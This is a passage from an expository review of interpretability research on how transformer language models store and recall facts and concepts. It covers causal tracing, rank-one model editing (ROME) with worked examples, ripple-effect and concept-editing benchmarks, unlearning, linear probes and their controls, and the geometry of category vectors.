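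These layers come earlier than the peak Meng and colleagues found at layer 15 of 48. Part of the difference may come from the methods, because locking finds the earliest sufficient layer, while causal tracing finds the layer where restoration has the largest effect.

Another operation, *isolate*, tests which layers up to that point the model needs. Hochman and colleagues ran the same prompt with Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. They then passed Merkel's embedding through only a chosen set of layers, feeding the output of each directly into the next chosen layer. At the name's position, the skipped layers in between received the activations for Bill Gates. If the answer was still "German", the skipped layers weren't needed.

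The search for a minimal path starts at the embedding and skips as many layers as possible at each step. In the Merkel example, jumping straight to layer 5 changed the model's answer from "German" to "English", but jumping to layer 4 did not. The next jump went from layer 4 to layer 8.

The average path used about 4.9 layers in Llama and 7.0 in Qwen, excluding the embedding, which Hochman and colleagues count as a step. So a single layer was rarely enough. In Qwen, 78.6% of paths skipped at least one layer before their last one, compared with 33.1% in Llama. The "non-contiguous" in the paper's title therefore describes Qwen much better than Llama.

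Hochman and colleagues conclude that each fact is stored across the weights of several layers, but their experiments are more direct evidence that recalling a fact takes several layers of processing. They say a layer on the path may extract part of the attribute, prepare the name for a later lookup, or convert an extracted attribute into a form the model can use. Only extraction requires the layer to store some of the fact. Each step also runs a whole layer, so the paths don't show whether attention or the MLP is responsible.

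The vector at the end of a path often isn't enough by itself for the model to recall the fact. Hochman and colleagues inserted this vector at the name's position in all later layers and gave every earlier layer the other person's activations. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In those cases, later tokens needed information they normally take from the name at earlier layers. In about 15% of paths, they needed information from the correct name as early as layer 0, before the model should have computed the attribute. The model may copy the name itself to later tokens and do part of the lookup at those positions.

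When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to end at any layer, they found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. For about a third of prompts, they could also join the beginning of the original path to the end of the alternative and still get the correct answer. They didn't try every combination, so there are probably more working paths than they found.

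Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary run may never use these backup routes, and suggest that the routes could be remnants of training. Where a backup route ends also depends on the experiment. When the skipped layers received Merkel's own earlier activations instead of those for Bill Gates, the backup routes ended roughly three or four layers later, but their length changed little.

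Backup routes complicate ablation in particular. If a researcher switches off the layers that a model normally uses and the model still gives the same answer, it may have used another route. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that the need for several steps could explain why the best layer for editing a fact often isn't the one that tracing identifies.

### What happens at the end of the question

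In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the last token of the prompt instead of the subject. They wanted to separate the fact itself, which they call content, from information about which fact to recall. In their main experiment, the 36-layer model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct answered questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?"

At each layer, they averaged the activations for countries on the same continent and found the two-dimensional space that separates Africa, Asia and Europe. This space served as their measure of content. For a pair such as Kenya and China, they then calculated

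$$d = (I - P)\,(h_{\text{Kenya}} - h_{\text{China}}),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at the end of each question, $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ projects onto the content space. What remains is the difference between the two questions that doesn't lie in the measured content. After one further correction, they used its direction as the request. They deleted or reversed the request and compared the damage with that of eight random changes of the same size.

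The request direction distinguished the two countries at every layer, but changing it harmed the answers no more than random changes did until layer 28. The content developed gradually, favoring the correct continent for 69.8% of questions at layer 21, 96.9% at layer 28 and all of them at layer 33. Deleting the content began to harm the answers at layer 27.

The measured direction captures only part of the request. Deleting it at layer 32 changed the model's preferred continent on none of 96 questions, and reversing it changed 15. Replacing the whole vector, which also transfers the content, changed all 96. Reversing the direction also moved the content at layer 36 toward the other country's continent. Deleting it had no reliable effect there, so the experiment failed one of the four comparisons that Wei and colleagues had specified in advance.

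The relevant layers differed in other models. In a version of the task that named two countries and asked about one, deleting content at layers 27–36 in Qwen, 14–28 in Llama-3.2-3B and 18–34 in Gemma-3-4B harmed the answers. A content change that the researchers derived from answers such as "Africa" also shifted answers such as "African" in all three models. However, it worked for only one of 11 codes in which the prompt assigned each continent a made-up word. The measured content is therefore broader than a preference for one word, but it doesn't support every way of expressing the fact.

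These late layers are compatible with the early ones that Hochman and colleagues found, because the experiments looked at different tokens. In the three-stage account, the subject's vector is ready in earlier layers, and the last token draws on it in later ones. Saying that a model recalls a fact "in layer 8" is therefore incomplete without specifying the token.

### Whether general knowledge sits in different layers

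Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, used causal tracing to look for where categories are stored. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 120,000 statements on 34 concepts, including groups of animals, human organ systems and the systems of a car. In three sizes of GPT-2, they traced only the statements that the model completed correctly. GPT-2 XL completed 20–23% of them correctly.

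Related categories depended on similar regions of the model, especially among the animals, but Burger and colleagues could not match the narrower groups within a category to separate regions. The animal groups form sequences from specific to general, and this table gives the layer whose MLP had the largest effect in GPT-2 XL at each step.

| Birds | Layer | Dogs | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crow | 5 | Dog | 16 |
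| Crows and ravens | 4 | Dogs, wolves and close relatives | 5 |
| Crow family | 16 | Dog-like carnivores | 15 |
| Perching birds | 5 | Carnivores | 15 |
| Birds | 15 | Mammals | 15 |
| Vertebrates and close relatives | 15 | Vertebrates and close relatives | 5 |
| Animals | 5 | Animals | 5 |
| Organisms with complex cells | 11 | Organisms with complex cells | 11 |

Down the columns, the layer numbers mostly jump between about 5 and about 15. If more general knowledge were located earlier or later in the network, they would rise or fall steadily. Taking only the strongest layer may exaggerate the jumps, since a small change in the data can change which of two nearly equal peaks is higher.

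The statements also test only one kind of generality. Burger and colleagues varied how broad a group each statement's subject came from, and they excluded the narrower groups from the broader ones. In the bird series, for example, the statements about vertebrates leave out birds. This design can show whether topics share a region, but not whether a rule such as "capitals are cities" is represented separately from the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

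Hochman and colleagues found a hint that broad relations need less processing. In some cases, the model needed fewer layers to recall which continent a place is on than to recall where a company has its headquarters. But the order of the relations differed between Llama and Qwen, and between the original and alternative paths. A continent fact such as "Kenya is in Africa" is also still about one particular country. And there are far fewer continents than headquarters cities to choose from, which could make continents easier to recall regardless of how general the relation is.

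Counting connections instead of layers gives no clearer pattern. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated GPT-2 Medium as a network of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. They removed connections one at a time and kept those whose removal noticeably lowered the probability of the correct answer. The model needed 102 connections to recall what kind of thing an object is and 451 to recall countries' capitals, as one might expect if general knowledge required fewer connections. Yet it needed only 92 to recall a person's native language, which is a specific fact, and 433 to recall the color inside a kind of fruit.

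These counts are hard to compare because the reduced networks did not work equally well. Yao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most probable tokens. On the examples used to build each network, the one for capitals kept all of the full model's correct answers, the one for kinds of objects kept 68%, and the one for fruit kept 20%.

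## Checking a location by editing it

If the weights of one layer store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the right change to those weights should make the model answer "Rome" when asked for the capital of France. The edited model should also give answers that follow from the new fact, for example that the Colosseum is in the French capital. It should still name Madrid as the capital of Spain.

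### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing with a test of this kind. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second weight matrix $W$ of a single MLP layer. It treats $W$ as a memory in which an input vector $k$, the key, retrieves the output $Wk$. Here the key is the list of all the layer's coefficients $m_i$ at one token, whereas in the formula of Geva and colleagues a key is a row of the first matrix.

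To make the key $k_*$ for "France" retrieve a new output $v_*$, the method replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one. The matrix $C$ measures how strongly the keys of ordinary text use each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Its inverse makes the change smaller along heavily used directions. The denominator scales the change so that $\hat{W}k_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so its rank is one.

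Suppose a layer has two coefficients and two outputs, where the first output raises the score of "Paris" and the second that of "Rome". The key for France is $(1,0)$, the key for Italy is $(0,1)$, and both $W$ and $C$ are the identity matrix, so France retrieves $(1,0)$ and Italy $(0,1)$. To give France the output $(0,1)$, the formula yields $\Lambda = (0,1)-(1,0) = (-1,1)$ and

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

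France now retrieves $(0,1)$, and Italy still does. But a third subject with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ used to retrieve $(0.6, 0.8)$ and now retrieves $(0, 1.4)$. Its key overlaps with France's, so it receives 0.6 of the change.

The matrix $C$ can reduce such side effects. Suppose the key to edit is $(1,1)$. If $C$ is the identity, a subject with the key $(0,1)$ receives half of the change. If ordinary text uses the second direction more, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the same subject receives only a fifth.

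In a real model, the researchers compute $k_*$ at the last token of the subject's name and average it over short random texts that end with the name. They find $v_*$ by searching for an output vector that makes the model predict "Rome" while keeping its predictions after "France is a" close to the original ones. Because this search works through all the later layers, it can find a vector that produces "Rome" whether or not the edited layer helped produce "Paris".

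The edits worked well on Meng and colleagues' own tests. They inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. In prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where the effects measured by tracing were also largest. Meng and colleagues took this agreement to confirm that these layers store facts.

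### Where editing works and where tracing points

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact instead of on average. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For each fact they traced the MLP layers and then tried ROME at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

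$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variance in this score, the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, larger tracing effects were associated with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). Edits within layers 4–9 changed many facts that tracing had located outside that range.

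The 94.7% is limited evidence on its own, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with scores for paraphrases and similar subjects, and with other editing methods whose success varied more. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, since a fact's location might matter more for those edits. Across all these versions, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. It added the most when they trained the model to give the correct answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses.

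Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough signal for "Rome" could outweigh the existing one for "Paris". In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The failure at the last layer fits this explanation, since no attention layer remains to carry the change from the subject to the end of the prompt. They acknowledge that it is still surprising that a fact can enter the stream at so many depths, because later layers depend on receiving the right kind of input from earlier ones.

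Hochman and colleagues attribute the mismatch between tracing and editing to the several steps that recall takes, since an edit could succeed by changing any of them. They haven't tested this explanation, because they did not edit any weights. The backup routes they found suggest that storage may also be redundant, but redundancy alone can't explain why single-layer edits succeed. If several layers supplied "Paris" independently, an edit to one layer would still have to override the others.

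Other evidence also suggests that a successful edit only weakly confirms a location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) develops a way to find the best possible edit to a model's activations at a given place. In one example where the usual evidence for a location looked strong, optimal edits at random places worked as well as retraining the whole model. The example concerns a behavior rather than a stored fact, but the same control would be useful for facts. A researcher who edits a fact at layer 6 should optimize an edit just as carefully at a layer that supposedly doesn't hold that fact.

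*Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) found that editing worked better overall after locating only 200 facts, about a quarter of the dataset, than after locating all of them. The paper concludes that similar facts may be stored in similar places, but the result could also mean that the exact place matters little.

### Whether the consequences of a fact change with it

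In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested what else changes after an edit. Their benchmark covers 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit. One edit, for example, gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the edited model should answer |
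|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Composition through the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson also has this sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
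| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The evaluation included only successful edits and questions whose original answers the model had known. Editing methods that changed the weights still averaged only 38–66% accuracy across the tests. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 26.5% for logical generalization and just under 38% for each kind of composition. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of the logical generalizations right for random facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which have more related facts to update.

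Relation specificity was also poor, at 37.6% for ROME on GPT-2 XL. The model had answered all these questions correctly before the edit, so the low score means that giving someone a new sibling, for example, often changed its answers about their mother. This may be because the key in the formula depends on the subject and not on the question, so the layer produces the new output whenever the model reads the name. Meng and colleagues' test on similar subjects could not reveal this damage, because it asked the same question about other subjects, not other questions about the edited subject.

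Weak reasoning might also explain why the edited models missed consequences of the new fact. To test this, Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. The models could work out more of the consequences than they did after a weight edit. However, a prompt makes this easier because the model can draw on the written fact at every later token.

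If a consequence of an edited fact doesn't update, that doesn't prove the edit missed the fact's location, because the model may have stored the consequence separately. Meng and colleagues noted a similar problem with reversed statements. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The ripple tests do rule out a model that stores each fact once and derives everything else from that copy, if ROME edits the copy cleanly.

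These results come from models released by 2023, and larger models handled the consequences of ROME edits better than smaller ones did. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*.

### Whether instances follow an edited concept

A general concept allows a more demanding test. If a model uses a stored definition of "publisher" to classify Victoria University Press as a publisher, a single edit to that definition should change how the model classifies every publisher.

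In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) collected 452 concepts with 8,767 instances and gave each concept the definition of another. They then asked the model whether the old instances still belonged to the concept. The table shows results for new definitions from the same broad group of concepts. "Definition learned" is the share of the new definition's tokens that the model predicted correctly, and "instances changed" is the score for instances that no longer belonged.

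| Model | Method | Definition learned (%) | Instances changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | ROME | 92.46 | 32.74 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 96.47 | 10.62 |

Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new definition, changed the definition but had almost no effect on the instances. The change extended beyond single-token predictions to the definitions LLaMA-2 wrote out itself, of which 366 were closer to the new meaning and 71 to the old. Definitions from unrelated groups produced nearly the same scores for instances, so the result doesn't depend on the old and new meanings being similar.

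The fine-tuning result is good evidence that these models don't look up the text of a definition to decide what belongs to a category, but weaker evidence that definition and classification share no concept at all. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a new response to "The definition of publisher is" without changing whatever it uses to classify things. Elhelo and colleagues similarly found that a model can learn a fact in one question format but not another.

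ROME's higher scores don't establish inheritance either. The edit changes what the layer outputs for the word "publisher", which also appears in the question about membership. A damaged representation of the word could make the model reject Victoria University Press without applying the new definition. To show inheritance, one would have to redefine "publisher" as a very tall building and find that the model then accepts skyscrapers as publishers. Wang and colleagues measured only whether the model stopped accepting old instances.

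They also traced one concept, "publisher", in LLaMA-2. For instances of the concept, the early effects came mostly from MLP layers, but for the concept itself, early attention layers also mattered. Changing one MLP layer may therefore miss part of the concept, though Hase and colleagues' results are a reason not to use tracing to choose where to edit.

Concepts are also harder to edit repeatedly than facts. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that ROME edits to concepts in LLaMA-2 damaged the model's general abilities sooner than edits to facts did. After 100 concept edits, the edits worked very poorly and the model performed very poorly on other tasks. The paper also found that ROME mostly changed the definitions of concepts, not the links between concepts and their instances.

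### Whether edited neurons hold knowledge or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that MLP weights hold patterns of which words go together, not facts. They first applied the neuron search from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to grammar. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also made "several" and "various" less likely, along with "scattered", which can grammatically come before singular nouns but occurs more often before plural ones. The neurons for facts and grammar were about equally concentrated and lay in the same upper layers.

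Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's decisions. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing neurons succeeded in only 1.66–47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME makes much stronger edits, so it was given harder tests. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Across three relations, ROME changed the target answer in at least 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, but scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms.

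The failure on reversed statements is less damaging than it seems, because Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME edits only one direction of a fact. A model could store the two directions separately and still hold both as facts. One kind of memory could also hold both facts and grammar, so finding grammar in the same layers doesn't show that facts are absent from them.

The synonym failures are harder to answer. Meng and colleagues' paraphrases changed the words around the subject but kept its name, so an edit tied to that exact name could still pass their test. Cohen and colleagues' alias test is the best evidence that edits are not tied to one name. Edits carried over to other names for the same subject with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. But some of those names share words, as "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" do, which makes the test easier than replacing "toothache"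 with "odontalgia".

The dispute is partly about what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues require a change to survive rewording, reversal and the substitution of synonyms. ROME's results fit well if knowledge can be a store of separate associations, but its edits have not located a single fact that the model can use in any form.

### Models with a known location

The tests so far are limited because nobody knows where the fact really is. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed in which the researcher decides which weights will store certain information before the model sees the data, so researchers can check a localization method's answer against a known location. The paper notes that treating one method's output as the correct answer wouldn't solve the problem, because other methods would then score well merely by agreeing with it.

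*LACUNA* is meant for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that first locate their target, including one that looks for neurons holding private information and one that disrupts the MLP vectors for a concept. But according to *LACUNA*, research from 2025 found that when unlearning succeeded, the reason was not that it targeted the weights localization methods had selected. This extends Hase and colleagues' result from replacing facts to removing them.

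Successful unlearning may depend more on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with other knowledge than on where it is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models with less overlap between their representations achieved a better trade-off between forgetting the target and keeping everything else. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, the subject with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ changed along with France because their keys overlapped, and knowing exactly which matrix stored both would not have prevented it.

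## Reading concepts from activations with probes

Tracing and editing mostly deal with one fact at a time. A general concept such as "city" applies to thousands of names, so researchers can compare the activations those names produce and look for what they share. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's activations without changing the model.

### Training and testing a probe

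To build a probe for "city", a researcher might run a model on 1,000 names of cities and 1,000 names of rivers, people and companies, all in the same sentence. The researcher saves the residual stream vector $h$ at the last token of each name after a chosen layer. The probe then calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for cities and close to 0 for everything else. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation extends along it.

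A probe's high accuracy on its training names is very weak evidence that the activations encode a concept. If each activation has 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always split 2,000 names perfectly into any two groups, including meaningless ones. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) warn that a probe can overstate what a network encodes by learning to solve the task itself. Researchers therefore use several controls.

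| Control | What the researcher does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Gives each name an arbitrary label and trains the same probe again | Whether the probe can succeed by memorizing names |
| Held-out entities | Tests on cities that were not in the training data | Whether the probe works beyond the names it was trained on |
| Held-out categories | Trains on European places and tests on Asian ones | Whether the probe relies on something peculiar to one group |
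| Intervention | Moves an activation along the probe's direction | Whether the direction affects the model's output |

Random labels are a useful control when the same names appear in both training and test sentences. If every test name is new, no probe can predict the random labels, so a probe will appear to pass the control regardless of what it has learned.

What a probe shows also depends on its negative examples, since a probe that separates cities from verbs may only have learned to detect names. In *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024) used harder negative examples to probe an older model, BERT. They compared sentences such as "I like ravens and other animals" with versions that ended in "other people", a wrong category of similar generality, or "other crows", a closely related bird. A linear classifier given only the attention between the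 two nouns identified the type of sentence with 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Similarity of meaning can't explain this, because ravens are also similar to crows. But only the first kind of sentence makes sense, so the classifier may partly have detected oddness. Regneri and colleagues reply that it also told the two odd kinds apart, with 85% accuracy.

In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a general rule carries over to a different vocabulary. They trained T5 and GPT-2 on an artificial translation task, then on a second task with the same grammar but new words. Training on the first task raised T5's accuracy on the second from 18.7% to 71.9%, and GPT-2's from 8.0% to 47.9%. A first task with a different grammar didn't help either model. This is good evidence that the models learned something more general than word combinations.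 But the experiment changed the models' weights, so it doesn't show which activations represent the grammar.

### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Even a probe that passes the first three controls shows only that the activations contain the information. For example, a probe might detect whether a city's name starts with a vowel, even if that information doesn't affect the model's output about the city's location.

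An intervention is the more direct test. The researcher adds a multiple of $w$ to an activation, lets the later layers run, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Adding the "city" direction to the activation at "Danube" and subtracting the "river" direction should make the model more likely to call the Danube a city. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output, so the researcher also needs to try random vectors of the same length.

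Behavioral tests show a similar gap between having information and using it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate nouns on 14 dimensions, such as emotion and sound. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, close to an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. But when the models listed whatever properties came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", no model's mix of emotional, social and other properties correlated with people's above 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97. The models could largely judge these dimensions when asked, but they didn't draw on them as people do when answering freely.

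### Categories as vectors

A probe gives one direction per concept. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) examines how the directions for broad and narrow concepts should relate to each other. It studies the model's final matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the model's last activation.

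They first transform the token vectors by whitening, which centers them on zero and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

Here $\gamma(y)$ is the original vector of token $y$, and the mean and covariance are taken over the whole vocabulary.

Park and colleagues then set a requirement for a vector that represents "animal". Adding it to the last activation should make animal words more likely without changing the balance between birds and mammals. If it also favored birds, it would be a mixture of two concepts. They prove that every animal word must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word a dot product of zero. It also follows that the step from a broad category to a narrower one is orthogonal to (at right angles to) the vector for the broad category:

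$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

A three-dimensional example satisfies all of these conditions. Let the vector for animal be $(2,0,0)$, for bird $(2,1,0)$ and for sparrow $(2,1,1)$. The table gives the dot product of each concept's vector with the vectors for four words.

| Word | Word's vector | Animal | Bird | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | (2, 1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
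| pigeon | (2, 1, −5) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| dog | (2, −4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| table | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to the last activation raises the scores of "sparrow", "pigeon" and "dog" by 4 each, so they gain on "table" but not on one another. Adding the bird vector raises only the scores of the two birds. The step from animal to bird is $(0,1,0)$, which is orthogonal to the animal vector. The step from bird to sparrow is $(0,0,1)$, which is orthogonal to both the animal and bird vectors. The angle between the animal and bird vectors themselves is only about 27 degrees, so they are not orthogonal to each other.

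The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Three alternatives form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the small open models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then measured how far the held-out words and random words extended along it. Under the theory, members should score 1 and non-members 0. For most noun categories in Gemma, the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored near 0.

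In a further calculation, adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" moved the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but those of reptiles relative to mammals by only −0.06. The effect varied across individual pairs of mammals and reptiles, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Because the direction is added just before the final matrix, its effect on the scores is the same in every context. The result therefore provides no evidence about whether earlier layers use the concept.

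### How much of the geometry arises by chance

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that the same geometry also appears where it shouldn't. The post applied Park and colleagues' code to made-up categories of around a hundred unrelated objects, and their vectors also looked orthogonal and formed polytopes. The vectors for animal categories did the same in a matrix of random numbers.

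Whitening is one reason. It pushes the token vectors toward being orthogonal to each other, and if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, it can make them exactly so. Take six tokens, a to f, with orthogonal vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and call a alone a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members, then

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{lant}} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot \ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

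so the step from blegg to lant is orthogonal to blegg, even though neither category means anything. (The post adds the vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2 instead of 0, but its argument works with averages.)

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 token vectors in only 2,048 dimensions, so they can't all be orthogonal. But random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Their cosines average 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or about 0.02. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence, and polytopes are even weaker evidence, because a few random points in a space this large almost always form one.

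This objection works against the polytopes and the simple plots, but is weaker against the relation between broad and narrow categories. If the vectors for "animal" and "bird" were unrelated random vectors of equal length, the step from "animal" to "bird" would have a cosine of about −0.71 with the animal vector, not 0, because the step subtracts that vector. The blegg example avoids this only because the lant is one of the words in the blegg average.

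Park and colleagues considered this problem of shared words. When they used every word in each category, shuffled vectors also gave cosines near 0. They then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so a word in the "bird" sample might be missing from the "animal" sample. The real vectors still gave cosines near 0, but the shuffled ones gave about −0.2. Combined with the results for held-out words, this is reasonable evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

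In the post's other example, words for joy scored around zero on the vector for sadness. Under Park and colleagues' definition, zero is the right score for any word that isn't about sadness, although the post argues that opposites should score negatively. Park and colleagues' vectors represent whether a word belongs to a category, so they may be a poor choice for placing words on a single scale from sad to joyful.

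Even if the geometry is real, the model may not have developed it for handling categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that much of it follows from how often words appear near each other. They measured this for words $i$ and $j$ as

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding both words in the same short stretch of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The formula corrects for how common each word is on its own. On average, $M$ fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. In the curve they fitted, each step reduced it by about 71%.

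Nava and Wyart prove that vectors built from such a pattern separate broad groups before narrow ones. Among organisms, the first pattern is common to all the words, the next strongest separates plants from animals, and the ones after that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same order in word2vec, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, and in Gemma 2B's final matrix. Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone also reproduced Park and colleagues' result, in which the step to a narrower category is close to orthogonal to the broad one. Word-pair statistics can therefore explain this geometry without a dedicated mechanism for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart's proof doesn't cover how a transformer learns, and they excluded words with several meanings.

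### One map per relation

The final matrix can show how a model arranges words, but a relation such as "plays the instrument" connects activations at different points in the network. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether one linear operation per relation could replace the last stage of recall, in which the model extracts an attribute from the subject's vector.

Let $s$ be the vector at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and $o$ the vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model's own calculation between them is complicated, but Hernandez and colleagues approximate it by

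$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r.$$

The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are specific to the relation and are the same for every musician. To find $W_r$, the researchers calculate how much each small change in $s$ would change $o$, and average the result over eight examples. The constant $\beta$ corrects for this method underestimating the size of the changes. Unlike a probe, the map comes from the model's own calculation and requires no training on labeled examples.

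They tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. The map matched the model much less often when applied to the subject's initial embedding instead of its middle-layer vector. The map therefore depends on the attributes that early layers add to the name. This suggests that the map carries the general relation and the subject's vector carries the specific fact.

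The division doesn't hold for every relation. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method matched the model's answer more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. The layer also matters. For athletes and their sports, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly, perhaps because later layers drop information about the subject to predict the next word.

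To check that the model uses what the map describes, the researchers ran it backwards. They changed the subject's vector by

$$\Delta s = W_r^{\dagger}(o' - o),$$

where $o'$ is the output vector for another musician, who plays the guitar, and $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W_r$. If the map is right, the model should now say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Such edits succeeded most often for the relations where the map also predicted the model's answers well, with a correlation of 0.84 across relations.

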